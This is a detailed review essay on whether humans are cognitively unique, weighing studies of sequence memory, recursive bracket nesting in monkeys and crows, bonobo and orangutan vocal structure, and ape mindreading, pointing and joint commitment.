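Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, tried to make it obvious why the order mattered. An experimenter dropped a paper towel and a reward into an upright, opaque tube. If the towel went in first, it blocked the reward from falling into a box below. In one condition, the experimenter then tipped the reward out of the tube. In the other, she took it from a separate box, so the order predicted the reward equally well but for no visible reason.

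Adults chose correctly 81 per cent of the time with the causal link and 69 per cent without it. Children aged three to 11 scored 78 and 52 per cent, and did not do as well without the link as with it until they were 11. One chimpanzee passed the causal version after 324 trials. Too few chimpanzees completed the test to show whether the causal link helped them.

Reindl and colleagues concluded that such tasks partly measure whether the participant realises that order matters. The same point could be made about the bonobo study, since a trial-and-error task gives no hint of what to look for. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) reply in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* that apes and monkeys still struggled and that fading memory traces might explain the chimpanzee's success. A large gap remains, because the children had only 12 test trials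 and the bonobos had thousands. But the children's scores make it unlikely that humans easily notice arbitrary order from an early age.

Cantlon and Piantadosi count the same 108 experiments as evidence for general capacity. If general capacity set the limit, monkeys should learn sequences faster than pigeons, but Ghirlanda and colleagues found no reliable difference in learning speed among the animal species. The proposal from Ghirlanda's group is also closer to a threshold theory, because it holds that humans record order faithfully and other animals do not.

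### What would count against greater capacity?

The capacity account would be hard to defend if young children with less capacity than apes did better at a particular task. Following a point may be such a task. Cantlon and Piantadosi repeat a claim that apes can do anything a child can do until the child is about three. Yet 14-month-olds can use a point to find a hidden toy, and apes in many studies could not. The task requires remembering one location, which should be within the capacity of a species that can remember five numerals.

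In the 2007 test battery, children matched chimpanzees on physical tasks but beat them on social ones, which raises a similar problem. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that social learning demands more capacity because the learner cannot control the pace. This may explain why apes did badly when they had to copy a solution after seeing it once, but it is less convincing for pointing, because a helper can hold the gesture for as long as the ape needs.

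The theory is hard to test because, as Cantlon and Piantadosi admit, nobody has a direct measure of overall capacity. They also say that social tasks may demand more information than tasks with objects. If researchers judged how demanding a task was by how badly apes did on it, no result could contradict the theory. Researchers would first need to measure capacity on unrelated tasks, such as by how quickly an animal's accuracy improves and where it levels off. They could then compare apes with children of similar capacity on pointing, analogies and grammar. If the differences disappeared, the confound argument would be right. If children kept a lead on one kind of task, they would probably have a more specific advantage.

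Capacity also may not be a single quantity. Humans forget about a third as fast as monkeys, but preschoolers learned the odd-object rule in about one-eleventh of the trials that chimpanzees needed. One estimate puts human picture memory at 50 times that of baboons, while Cantlon and Piantadosi write at one point that evolution doubled human capacity. A single change could affect some tasks more than others, but the theory does not yet predict which ones or by how much.

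### Several capacities with separate histories

In *What enables human language?*, Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025) also reject single-trait explanations, but they argue that language arose from a combination of several capacities, each with its own evolutionary history, rather than from one general quantity. Some of these capacities are old, some occur in other animals and some first served another purpose. They call their framework biocultural because they think communities also had to pass communication systems from one generation to the next before a structured language could emerge. They think the relevant changes took hundreds of thousands of years, or perhaps millions.

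Their first case is vocal production learning, the ability to add to or change one's sounds after hearing others. Apes largely lack it, but humans, seals and songbirds have it, as do some bats, whales and elephants. Much of what researchers know about its genetics comes from studying a gene called FOXP2. In 2001, researchers traced a speech disorder in a family known as KE to a change in a single letter of this gene. The disorder makes it hard to coordinate the mouth and face movements of speech, and it affected half the relatives over three generations. Researchers have since found other harmful changes to FOXP2 in at least 28 people from 17 families, usually with similar speech problems.

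FOXP2, sometimes called a "language gene", is much older than language. Other mammals, birds, reptiles and fish have versions of it. Mice with the KE family's mutation are slow to learn new movements, and young zebra finches have trouble learning songs when researchers reduce the gene's activity in a brain area the birds use for song.

The gene's protein changed in two places on the human line, after the split from chimpanzees but before the split from Neanderthals about 600,000 years ago. One study of mice given these two changes found no effect on the calls of adult males, while another found more complex calls in social situations. Arnon and colleagues stress that no single genetic change could produce a brain that learns sounds.

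Jackendoff and Pinker objected that song learning in birds evolved separately and so has no bearing on when vocal learning arose in humans. Arnon and colleagues agree that it evolved separately, but think the ability evolved from the same ancient genetic and neural parts in both birds and humans. If so, songbirds can help explain how vocal learning evolved in humans, though not when. But vocal learning cannot be the whole difference between humans and apes. Deaf people have full languages without speech, and apes have flexible hands but have not developed a sign language.

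### Structure from repeated copying

The second case concerns how language became systematic. Arnon and colleagues call a set of behaviours systematic if it can be described more briefly than by listing every instance. English plurals are mostly systematic, since "add -s" is much shorter than a list of plural nouns. To study how such patterns arise, researchers use iterated learning. Each participant learns from what the previous one produced, so a chain of participants represents a series of generations.

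One of these experiments used captive baboons, which do not pass on a learned communication system in the wild.

1. A baboon saw a randomly generated visual pattern and earned a reward for reproducing it.
2. The experimenters gave the pattern it produced, mistakes included, to another baboon as its model.
3. That baboon's version became the model for the next, and so on along the chain.

The patterns became more systematic as they passed from one baboon to the next, even though the baboons were rewarded only for copying. This is probably because regular patterns are easier to remember, so they survive copying, while irregular ones keep changing until they become regular. The experimenters supplied a reason to copy and a chain of learners, both of which baboons lacked. The patterns had no meaning, though, so the experiment does not explain compositionality.

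Experiments with people are closer to language. Volunteers asked to describe a ball bouncing down a hill using only gestures tend to show the bouncing and the descent in one movement. As each person learns the gestures from the one before, people increasingly use separate gestures for the bouncing and the descent, which can then be combined with other gestures. Nicaraguan Sign Language changed in much the same way as new groups of children learned it. The volunteers already had a language, so the experiments show that copying can produce this structure in modern human minds, but not how those minds evolved.

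Repeated learning can also turn a slight inductive bias (a preference for one generalisation over others that fit the same data) into a rule that everyone follows. If each generation has a 5 per cent chance of replacing an irregular plural with a regular one, and the change is never reversed, the regular form has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of taking over within 50 generations.

Arnon and colleagues describe a model in which this can weaken inborn biases over time. If a slight bias produces nearly the same language as a strong one, natural selection does little to preserve the strong one against harmful mutations. This gives Heyes a better answer to Del Giudice, who asked why selection would not have favoured genes that made cultural skills easier to learn.

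### The wish to tell others things

The third case is the drive to share information, which Arnon and colleagues call *Mitteilungsbedürfnis*, German for the need to tell others things. Apes that have learned some human signs use them mostly to make requests. Deaf children without access to a sign language invent their own gestures. Tomasello considers a similar motive central to human uniqueness, but Arnon and colleagues treat it as one part among several.

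They suggest that the motive may have grown stronger as humans became less aggressive, somewhat as domestic animals do. Their example is the Bengalese finch, a domesticated form of the wild white-rumped munia. It is less aggressive than the munia, has lower stress hormone levels and sings more complex songs. Bengalese finches can learn munia songs, but munias struggle to learn the finches' songs. Temperament and song both changed during domestication, but the comparison does not show that one change caused the other.

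### One quantity or many parts?

Cantlon and Piantadosi reject theories that rely on many separate adaptations, because their supporters can always add another adaptation to explain another ability. This is a reasonable worry about Arnon and colleagues, who do not claim that their three cases are the only or main parts of language. But what humans can do is not their only evidence for these parts. Songbirds learn sounds without having language, and the FOXP2 mutation mainly disrupts speech. Both are evidence that vocal learning is partly separate from the rest of language.

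General capacity also has difficulty explaining vocal learning. Zebra finches can learn songs despite their tiny brains, whereas chimpanzees, which can remember five numerals at a glance, learn hardly any new sounds. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that vocal learning is a sensorimotor skill, since they accept that species differ in specialised brain areas for perception and movement. In that case, capacity might explain human reasoning, but speech would have required at least one other change.

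The two accounts disagree more directly about motivation. Cantlon and Piantadosi give inborn social preferences a small role because they think these mainly affect how often a learner encounters useful examples. They point out that apes fail to match children even with plenty of social teaching from people. But limited capacity does not explain why apes that have learned some signs mostly make requests. "Dog there" is as short as "give banana", so an ape that can ask for a banana should also have enough capacity to mention a dog.

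## Do other animals combine and nest signals?

The capacity account predicts that other animals can manage some nesting, while the syntax account predicts none in their communication. Researchers have tested these predictions by teaching animals sequences in which one pair of items sits inside another, and by looking for structure in the calls of wild apes.

### Why brackets make a better test

Many laboratory tests compare the patterns ABAB and AABB, where A and B are two classes of sound or picture. ABAB gets longer when another AB is added at the end. Putting one AB inside another gives AABB, and doing so again gives AAABBB. Linguists call this nesting centre-embedding. "The mouse the cat chased ran" has the same form as AABB, with two nouns followed by two verbs.

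To check an ABAB sequence of any length, a listener needs to remember only the last item. AABB is harder because the listener must remember how many As came before the first B. A device with a fixed number of internal states cannot do this for every length, since a long enough run of As will exceed what it can track. Researchers therefore hoped that AABB would show whether animals can process nested structures.

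But a listener can pass this test by counting. Three As followed by three Bs are correct no matter which A goes with which B. Counting is not enough with different kinds of brackets, because each closing bracket must match its own opening bracket, and the last to open must be the first to close. So ( [ ] ) is correct, but ( [ ) ] is not, because its pairs cross even though it has the right number of brackets. The sentence about the mouse also depends on matching, since the listener has to pair the cat with the chasing and the mouse with the running.

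### Tamarins, starlings and baboons

In 2004, Fitch and Hauser tested people and cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, on spoken syllables arranged in two patterns, ABAB and AABB. The people learned both patterns but the tamarins learned only ABAB, which seemed to support the hypothesis that Fitch and Hauser published with Chomsky. Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues point out in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians* (2020) that the test didn't require matching particular As with particular Bs. In later experiments with similar methods, people did not notice when a sequence had the right number of As and Bs but the wrong pairs. They had probably been counting, or listening for the switch from A to B. If people can pass the test without using recursion, the tamarins' failure doesn't show that they lacked it.

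Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2006), in *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*, had more success with European starlings. They made sequences from eight "rattles" (A) and eight "warbles" (B) recorded from one male, and trained 11 birds to respond to one pattern, AABB or ABAB, and ignore the other. Nine learned to do so, after an average of about 30,000 trials. In further tests, four of these birds classified new AABB and ABAB sequences correctly more often than chance. They did the same with sequences of six and eight sounds, although they had trained only on sequences of four. They also treated sequences with unequal numbers of rattles and warbles, such as AAABB, differently from AAABBB, so they had not simply learned "some rattles, then some warbles".

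Gentner and colleagues ruled out several other shortcuts, such as listening only to the first two sounds. They did not rule out that the birds compared the number of rattles with the number of warbles. That would be enough to pass, because any rattle could go with any warble.

Birds can also appear to follow a rule without having learned one. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) discusses zebra finches that had learned to respond to ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. If the finches had learned to respond whenever the first and last sounds matched, they should also have responded to ABBA, but they mostly ignored it. Fading memory traces predict this result better than a rule does, because ABBA ends in BBA, which the finches had learned to ignore.

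In 2012, the psychologist Arnaud Rey and his colleagues reported that baboons which had learned to link pairs of shapes spontaneously responded in a centre-embedded order, with one pair nested inside the other. They attributed this to association and the limits of working memory rather than a rule for nesting. When an animal sees the first members of two pairs, the more recent one is fresher in its memory, so it may choose that one's partner first. Ferrigno and colleagues reply that such work had not tested whether animals apply a nested order to new combinations when they are free to choose any order.

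### The bracket test

Ferrigno and colleagues, including Cantlon and Piantadosi, gave that test to three rhesus macaques, 50 American children aged three to five, ten American adults and 37 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, most of whom had little schooling. Each participant learned to touch four brackets in the order { }, then another four in the order { [ ] }. The brackets' positions on the screen or table changed from trial to trial. The monkeys took an average of 1,368 trials to learn each list.

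The participants then received the two inner pairs together for the first time, and the experimenters accepted any order. What they did would depend on what they had learned:

- Someone who had learned only that certain brackets came second and others third would produce nested and crossed orders equally often.
- Someone who had learned which bracket directly followed which would put the pairs side by side, as in [ ].
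- Someone who had learned that one pair goes inside another would produce ( [ ] ) or [ ].

All three human groups nested the brackets more often than they crossed them, but the monkeys did not. Ferrigno and colleagues then trained the monkeys on two more lists and repeated the test. Two of the monkeys now preferred nested orders to crossed ones, while the third mostly put the pairs side by side.

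Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, repeated the test with two carrion crows. The crows preferred nested orders after only two training lists. They had needed more trials than the monkeys to learn those lists, but unlike the monkeys they had no earlier experience of such tasks. The results of the first test with two pairs, and of the monkeys' second attempt, were:

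| Group | Nested, as % of all responses | Nested, as % of nested and crossed |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 93 | 93 |
| Tsimane' adults | 63 | 74 |
| US children | 43 | 72 |
| Monkeys, first attempt | 26 | 48 |
| Monkeys, after more training | 25 | 72 |
| Crows | 38 | 68 |

Touching the brackets at random would give 8 per cent in the first column and 50 per cent in the second. After the extra training, the monkeys nested no more often overall, but they crossed the pairs less often, which raised their score in the second column to the children's level.

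In a further experiment, Ferrigno and colleagues gave the monkeys 30 lists of brackets they had never seen. For the first five trials with each list, any order earned a reward. After that, only nested orders did. In the early trials, 55 per cent of the nested and crossed responses were nested. One monkey, Beyoncé, reached 68 per cent, while the other two were close to 50. The evidence that a monkey can apply nested order to new brackets therefore comes mostly from one animal.

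Ferrigno and colleagues think limited working memory explains part of the gap between the species. Among the children they analysed, those who could repeat longer strings of digits tended to nest more often. This fits the information-capacity account, but memory accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation in how often the children nested.

### Did the animals need recursion?

Rey pointed out that the experimenters had put a border around every closing bracket in both the monkey and the crow studies. He told Scientific American that an animal could learn that bordered symbols belong near the end. He and his colleague Joël Fagot argued that the crows could have combined this with a tendency to peck ) straight after (, which they had practised.

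These two habits are enough to produce a nested sequence from two pairs. The crow first pecks the two brackets without borders, say ( and then [. It then pecks ], the partner of the last bracket it pecked. Only ) remains, so the crow completes ( [ ] ) without having to remember that ( was still open. The monkeys could have nested familiar brackets in the same way. They had no practised associations for new brackets, but the two halves of each pair looked alike, so they could have matched them by appearance.

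Liao and colleagues accept that two pairs cannot exclude such explanations, so they also tested the crows on three. The crows learned two six-bracket sequences and then received new mixtures of the pairs. They nested all three pairs correctly in 43 per cent of their responses, whereas pecking at random would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. The crows could have nested some mixtures by keeping each pair in the position it had held in the learned sequences, and they nested 65 per cent of these. Other mixtures combined pairs that had held the same position, and the crows nested 31 per cent of those.

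Liao and colleagues consider the 31 per cent compelling evidence of recursion because the positions the crows remembered conflicted in those trials. They add that in some mixtures, no pair's two halves had been neighbours in the six-bracket training. However, the middle pairs in that training had been inner pairs in earlier experiments, so the crows had already practised pecking the two halves of each one in succession.

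Random pecking is also too easy a standard to beat. A crow that pecked the three opening brackets first and then guessed would nest all three pairs one time in six. If it also matched the last bracket it had opened and guessed only the final two, it would succeed half the time. A result of 31 per cent exceeds what the first strategy would give, but it could come from the second with some mistakes. We would need to know whether the crows reliably closed the middle pair after the innermost one, which would show that they remembered more than the last bracket they opened.

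According to Smithsonian Magazine, neither the monkey study nor the crow study persuaded Chomsky. A stricter test would be to train animals to nest two pairs and see whether they could then nest three without further practice. Liao and colleagues decided against this because even children find it hard to extend a pattern to a deeper level. In *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, adults practised sequences with up to three levels of embedding, and only about 40 per cent got their first sequence with four levels right. Even that task could be solved by counting.

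A newer study of adults, *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey, 2025), compared nested with crossed orders. A nested order suits a memory that retrieves the last item first, like a pile of plates, while a crossed order suits one that retrieves the first item first, like a queue. Adults learned both but found the crossed order easier. One might expect the opposite if they were using a mental system specialised for nesting. The task may therefore measure general memory for sequences more than grammar. If so, an animal's success or failure at it is weak evidence about whether the animal has Merge.

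De Gregorio, Gamba and Lameira (2025) point out in *Third‐order self‐embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans* that these experiments tested birds and monkeys. If monkeys can nest brackets, apes probably can too, because humans, apes and Old World monkeys such as macaques share an ancestor. But no monkey or crow is known to use nested sequences to communicate, so researchers have also studied the natural calls of apes.

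### What bonobos and chimpanzees do with their calls

Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* opens with people's ability to embed phrases within phrases, then reports that such abilities are not entirely absent in animals. The bonobo study it describes was about combining two calls, not embedding. It helps to keep three abilities apart:

- Combining calls means regularly producing one with another. Several species of birds and primates do this.
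- Combining calls compositionally means that the meaning of the combination depends on the meanings of the parts. There is evidence of simple addition of meanings in some birds and primates. The evidence that one call can modify another comes mainly from bonobos and chimpanzees, and critics dispute it.
- Nesting without limit means putting one combination inside another, and being able to do so again and again. Nobody has shown this in the calls of any animal.

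Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend studied wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo for *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (2025). They adapted a method that linguists use to estimate the meanings of words from their contexts. "Tea" and "coffee", for instance, often appear near "cup" and "drink", so a computer can identify them as similar in meaning without a dictionary. For bonobo calls, the researchers used what was happening when each call was made as the context.

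1. Berthet made 700 recordings over five months and noted about 300 details for each, such as whether the caller was feeding and how others reacted. The New York Times (2025) counts 567 single calls and 425 pairs in her data.
2. The team used these details to place each call on a "map" with five dimensions. Calls that bonobos made in similar circumstances lay close together.
3. They placed pairs of calls on the same map and compared them with the single calls. If the meaning of a pair was related to the meanings of its parts, they classed it as compositional.
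4. They then asked whether adding the two meanings could explain the meaning of the pair. If it could not, they classed the pair as nontrivial.

The team found four compositional combinations, three of them nontrivial. Each of the seven common call types appeared in at least one of the four.

One nontrivial combination is a peep followed by a whistle. On its own, a peep seems to mean something like "I would like to …", and a whistle "let's stay together". Bonobos use the combination in tense social situations, including sex and dominance displays. In one recording in the University of Zurich's *Bonobos Combine Calls in Similar Ways to Human Language*, a bonobo drags a branch in front of the group. Berthet says the team does not know exactly what the combination means.

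Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, a computational linguist, suggested to Scientific American that the nontrivial pairs might be idioms, like "break a leg". Berthet and her colleagues think this is unlikely because the meanings of the pairs are still related to those of the calls in them. But that relation does not show that bonobos work out the meaning of a pair from its parts, because they could learn four combinations one at a time. English speakers can understand "small whale" the first time they hear it because "small" changes the meaning of "whale" much as it changes the meaning of "elephant". If a peep changed the meaning of several other calls in the same way, the idiom explanation would be much less plausible.

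Cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips thinks the method may measure something other than compositionality. He argues that the combinations of molecules bacteria use to signal to one another seem to meet most of its criteria too. The method also depends on sorting calls into the right types. Wegdell, Schamberg and colleagues (2025) describe their study, *An updated vocal repertoire of wild adult bonobos (Pan paniscus)*, as the first to check such a classification quantitatively for bonobos or chimpanzees.

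To study what listeners understand by a call, rather than just when bonobos make it, researchers can play recordings to other animals. Clay and Zuberbühler (2011), in *Bonobos Extract Meaning from Call Sequences*, taught four captive bonobos to look for kiwi in one place and apples, which they liked less, in another. They then played sequences of calls that a familiar bonobo had made on finding one of the two foods. Single call types were poor guides to food quality, but whole sequences were more informative, and Clay and Zuberbühler concluded that listeners used them. A listener could do this by noticing which calls were most common in a sequence, so the experiment does not show that one call modified another.

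Evidence from chimpanzees makes it more likely that such combinations go back to the ancestors of all three species. In 2025, Cédric Girard-Buttoz and his colleagues reported that wild chimpanzees combine pairs of calls in several ways, with some pairs having meanings related to their parts and others seeming to have new ones. The review *Utterance evolution* concludes that chimpanzees and bonobos combine calls to add to or change their meaning. It also notes that infant chimpanzees mostly use single signals, whereas adults rely on combinations. The chimpanzee study, like the bonobo one, inferred meanings from circumstances, so similar doubts apply. If some chimpanzee pairs do have meanings unrelated to their parts, the idiom explanation becomes more plausible for at least some bonobo calls.

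### Rhythms within rhythms

The claim closest to recursion in ape calls concerns the rhythm of orangutan calls rather than their meaning. Male orangutans make "long calls" that attract females and deter rivals. Lameira, Hardus and colleagues analysed 66 of these calls from Borneo in *Recursive self-embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans* (2024). The main pulses came at regular intervals, on average 1.7 seconds apart. Some pulses broke up into shorter sounds, which also came at regular intervals, on average 0.12 to 0.24 seconds apart. They call this recursion because one regular rhythm sits inside another.

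By their definition, Russian dolls and branching trees are recursive too. But layers alone are not evidence that a recursive procedure produced them. A clock that ticks every second and chimes every hour has a fast rhythm within a slow one, but it does not need to feed its chimes back into whatever produces its ticks.

Lameira and colleagues reply that the fast rhythms are not a by-product of the slow one. The body can produce fast vibrations as simple multiples of a slower one, but the orangutans' fast intervals were about 1/22 as long as the slow ones. They also found three kinds of fast rhythm, and argue that separate processes would have interfered with one another and disturbed the main beat. These arguments are reasonable against a simple physical cause but weaker against a slow mechanism that starts a faster one, because the two would not need to keep to a simple ratio.

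One reviewer of the preprint of *Recursive self-embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans* thought its conclusion about recursion was unjustified. A reviewer of the revised version found the evidence for the rhythms themselves robust.

De Gregorio and colleagues later claimed three levels of rhythm in the alarm calls of seven female orangutans in Sumatra. An experimenter crawled along the forest floor under a sheet with a tiger pattern or one of three other prints, and the team analysed 14 recordings of the females' responses. They grouped calls less than 0.2 seconds apart into combinations, combinations less than 2 seconds apart into bouts, and bouts less than 20 seconds apart into series. They found regular timing at all three levels, although within combinations the regularity was clear only in responses to the tiger pattern.

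The researchers chose those cut-offs, so the three levels partly reflect how they divided up the calls. Sorting pauses by length puts similar ones together, which may make the timing at each level look more regular than it is. Neither orangutan study shows that regrouping the calls changes their meaning, as regrouping the words does in "old men and women".

### Could an animal ever show unlimited nesting?

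Nobody can observe unlimited nesting, even in people. Liao and colleagues note that most human sentences do not go beyond two levels of centre-embedding. We credit people with an unlimited rule partly because limited memory seems to explain why they struggle with deeper nesting. A defender of animal recursion could give the same explanation for a crow that fails with four pairs of brackets.

Making a task easier to remember can help show whether an animal is limited by its memory or by the rule it has learned. People can match deeply nested brackets on paper because they can see which ones are still open. Ferrigno and colleagues suggest testing whether humans and other animals could manage more levels if the task demanded less memory. For example, the screen could keep showing every open pair in the order the animal touched them. If an animal trained on two pairs then nested three, four and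 five without further training, limited memory would be a good explanation for its earlier failures. If it still managed only two, it had probably learned a procedure that works only for two pairs.

Researchers could look for wild apes using one combination of calls as part of a larger one. If bonobos added a third call to a peep-whistle, and it modified the meaning of the whole pair, that would be a small step towards the structure of "Sue read old letters". Proponents of the syntax account would then have to explain why apes stop there. The findings on pairs of calls are still compatible with a narrower claim about human uniqueness, that only humans build meaningful combinations out of other combinations and can keep doing so.

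## Do apes share attention, goals and knowledge?

Apes could combine calls without considering what their listeners know, so the research on calls does not test shared intentionality. Researchers have tested its parts separately, and some matter more to the theory than others. Tomasello already accepts that apes know what others see and want, and he co-wrote the first report that apes anticipate the mistakes others make because of false beliefs. His claim that only humans have shared intentionality would be hard to defend if apes shared attention for its own sake, felt obligated to a partner, or told others things just to help them.

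### What apes expect others to believe

In a false-belief test, the participant knows something that another person gets wrong and has to predict what that person will do. Apes failed such tests repeatedly before Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, tried a method developed for infants, which only requires looking. They showed films to captive apes (19 chimpanzees, 15 bonobos and seven orangutans took part) and tracked their eyes. In outline, one of the stories was:

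1. A man watches someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks.
2. The man leaves. While he is away, the figure in the costume runs off.
3. The man comes back and walks towards the haystacks.

As the man approached, the apes tended to look at the haystack where he wrongly believed the figure was. They had seen the figure run off, so they were not just looking at where it really was.

An ape could do this without knowing anything about beliefs if it had learned rules about behaviour. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* gives one such rule, that a person will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body faces it. The apes may have had a similar rule, that people go back to where they last saw something. Heyes proposed an even simpler explanation, that movements on the screen drew the apes' eyes to one side. In *A test of the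 submentalizing hypothesis* (2017), Krupenye and colleagues replaced the man with a moving shape, and the apes no longer looked in the same pattern.

Rules about behaviour are harder to exclude, because captive apes watch people all day. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues therefore gave apes experience of a new kind of barrier. It looked solid from a distance, but up close some apes found they could see through it and others found they could not. The apes then watched a film in which a person was behind such a barrier while someone moved the object he wanted. Apes that had found the barrier opaque looked in anticipation at the object's old place, while those that had found it see-through did not. They had never seen how anyone behaves behind this barrier, so they must have drawn on what they had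 been able to see themselves.

This is better evidence that apes understand what others see than that they understand what others believe. An ape that works out that the man did not see the move could still predict his search with the rule that people look where they last saw something. Apes also distinguished true from false beliefs when they had to help a person instead of just watching (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017, *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*), but the same rule might explain that result too. Failures to replicate a similar test of where toddlers look are another reason for caution, especially as the two eye-tracking studies of apes came largely from the same team.

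Even a clear success would not refute Tomasello. In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, he allows that apes may be sophisticated mindreaders but thinks they lack the human notion of belief, which involves comparing one person's perspective with another's and with reality. Predicting that someone will look in the wrong haystack may not require that comparison.

### Telling a partner where the food is

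Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether apes act on what a partner does not know. Three male bonobos, including Kanzi, each sat across a table from a human partner and watched a second person hide food under one of three cups. A barrier stood between the partner and the cups. In half of the critical trials, it had a window that let the partner see where the food went. After the second person removed the barrier, the partner waited ten seconds and wondered aloud where the food was. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got it.

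The odds that a bonobo would point were about 3.4 times as high when the partner had not seen the food being hidden, and the bonobos also pointed sooner. They usually chose the right cup. One of them, Nyota, also took part in a control experiment. He pointed more when an ignorant partner was there than when nobody was, so he was not merely reaching for the food. Each bonobo completed 24 trials of each kind, but the sample was only three animals. In a Michigan Public (2025) report on the study, the researcher Catherine Crockford called it a valuable contribution and noted that the effect held for "at least two of three bonobos".

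Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objected that trained habits could explain the result. Before and during the test, the bonobos had many practice trials in which the partner saw the food being hidden and then gave it to them whether or not they pointed, so they may have learned not to bother pointing. The trials with a window resembled this practice, so they went on not pointing. When the partner had not seen the food being hidden, bonobos that did nothing got it in only a third of the trials, which gave them a reason to point. They may also have learned from years with humans that pointing is generally rewarded.

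Townrow and Krupenye replied to another letter but do not seem to have published a reply to Tauzin, though their original paper contains a partial answer. If the bonobos were learning from the test's rewards, their pointing should have changed over the course of the test, and Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that it did. The bonobos could still have been relying on habits from earlier in life. Both kinds of trial also had a barrier and a ten-second wait, unlike the easiest practice trials, so the bonobos must have noticed that the window mattered. But they could have noticed only that the food comes when the partner's face is visible during the hiding. To exclude that rule, researchers could repeat this experiment with the barrier from the eye-tracking study, which looks the same whether or not a person can see through it.

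Amanda Royka and Laurie Santos raised a different problem in their letter *Informing does not require attributing ignorance* (2025). They imagine a prisoner who sees a stranger walk past a window near the key to her chains. She would bang on the glass and point without knowing what the stranger knows. The bonobos may likewise have had no expectation about their partner, which is different from thinking him ignorant. An ape that understands ignorance should expect an ignorant person to search for information, and should be surprised if he finds food on his first try in one of 50 hiding places. In *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye agreed that their experiment alone cannot rule out that the bonobos had no expectation, and they endorsed the proposed tests of these predictions.

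The bonobos were also pointing to get food for themselves, so the experiment tests whether they can take another's ignorance into account but leaves open whether apes want to inform anyone. *Thirty years of great ape gestures* reports that, in the only two systematic studies, 96 to 98 per cent of what language-trained apes signed were requests, and the rest had no clear function.

Wild chimpanzees provide better evidence of helpful informing. Townrow and Krupenye describe a study by Crockford and her colleagues in which chimpanzees gave more warning calls about a snake when their companions did not know about it. The callers already knew about the snake, so they seem to have been warning the others, although their companions' ignorance may also have made them more agitated. By contrast, in an experiment described by Tomasello, a chimpanzee could see which of two boxes held the tools that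 she and her partner both needed. She often sat close to the correct box but never clearly gestured towards it, and her partner chose at random. She had as much to gain from pointing as the bonobos did. Perhaps apes learn to point for humans because humans respond to it.

### Understanding a helpful gesture

Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, suspected that apes fail to follow a human's point because they are too busy looking for food to attend to the person, and not because they miss the helpful intention. They gave nine sanctuary chimpanzees a key that would open one of two boxes, 150 centimetres apart. One box held tools for getting grapes. An experimenter between the boxes gave different cues in different sessions:

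| Cues | Correct choices (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|
| Calling the chimpanzee's name, imitating food grunts, looking and pointing | 73% |
| Looking and pointing | 53% |
| Imitating food grunts and looking | 46% |

Only the first result was reliably better than guessing. It falls between the scores of 14- and 18-month-old children on similar tests (64 and 77 per cent). The experimenter pointed with her arm across her body, and her finger was never right beside a box, so the chimpanzees were probably not just going to whatever was near her hand.

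This weakens one of the main arguments for a difference between apes and infants. It also weakens the objection that the capacity account has trouble explaining why apes could not follow a point. But nine chimpanzees is a small sample, and no condition combined the name and the grunts with looking but not pointing, so it is uncertain how much the pointing added. Following an arm to a box also requires less than thinking "he intends that I know where the food is". The chimpanzees' choices can be explained without mentioning intentions, but that would be hard to do if they passed a test like Kristin Liebal's, in which the meaning of a point depended on what infants had been doing with the adult.

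### Starting, stopping and starting again

People usually exchange looks or greetings before doing something together, and take leave of each other afterwards. Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, looked for similar behaviour in captive apes. Mutual looks or signals came before 90 per cent of grooming and play sessions among bonobos and 69 per cent among chimpanzees. They also marked the end of 92 per cent of bonobo sessions and 86 per cent of chimpanzee sessions. Bonobos kept these openings and endings shorter with close companions, much as people are less formal with friends, but chimpanzees did not.

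The figures for endings overstate the similarity to humans, because a glance from one ape at the other was enough to count as an ending. An ape also has a practical reason to check with a partner before wrestling him or touching a sensitive part of his body, since either can lead to a fight. In humans, these exchanges help create a sense of obligation, but Heesen and colleagues distinguish the exchanges from the obligation, and apes might have only the exchanges.

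A related study, *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions*, recorded what apes did after 1,052 interruptions by noises, companions and other outside events. They resumed with the same partner 71 per cent of the time, usually with the same kind of play or by grooming the same part of the body. After an interruption by food, they did so only 28 per cent of the time. In most cases when they resumed, neither ape had moved away, so they may simply have gone back to the companion still beside them.

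Tomasello thinks that the apes resumed because they enjoyed grooming and play, and that commitment shows only when keeping it means giving something up. In one experiment he cites, pairs of chimpanzees worked together for food, but one of them could collect her reward halfway through. She nearly always took it and left. Children in the same situation waited to enjoy their reward until the other child had one. The figure for food interruptions fits his interpretation but is weak evidence, because people also leave a game when dinner arrives. People usually say something before they leave, and bonobos may do something similar. In an earlier experiment by the same team, some bonobos signalled to their grooming partner before breaking off, and did so more often if the partner outranked them or was not a close companion.

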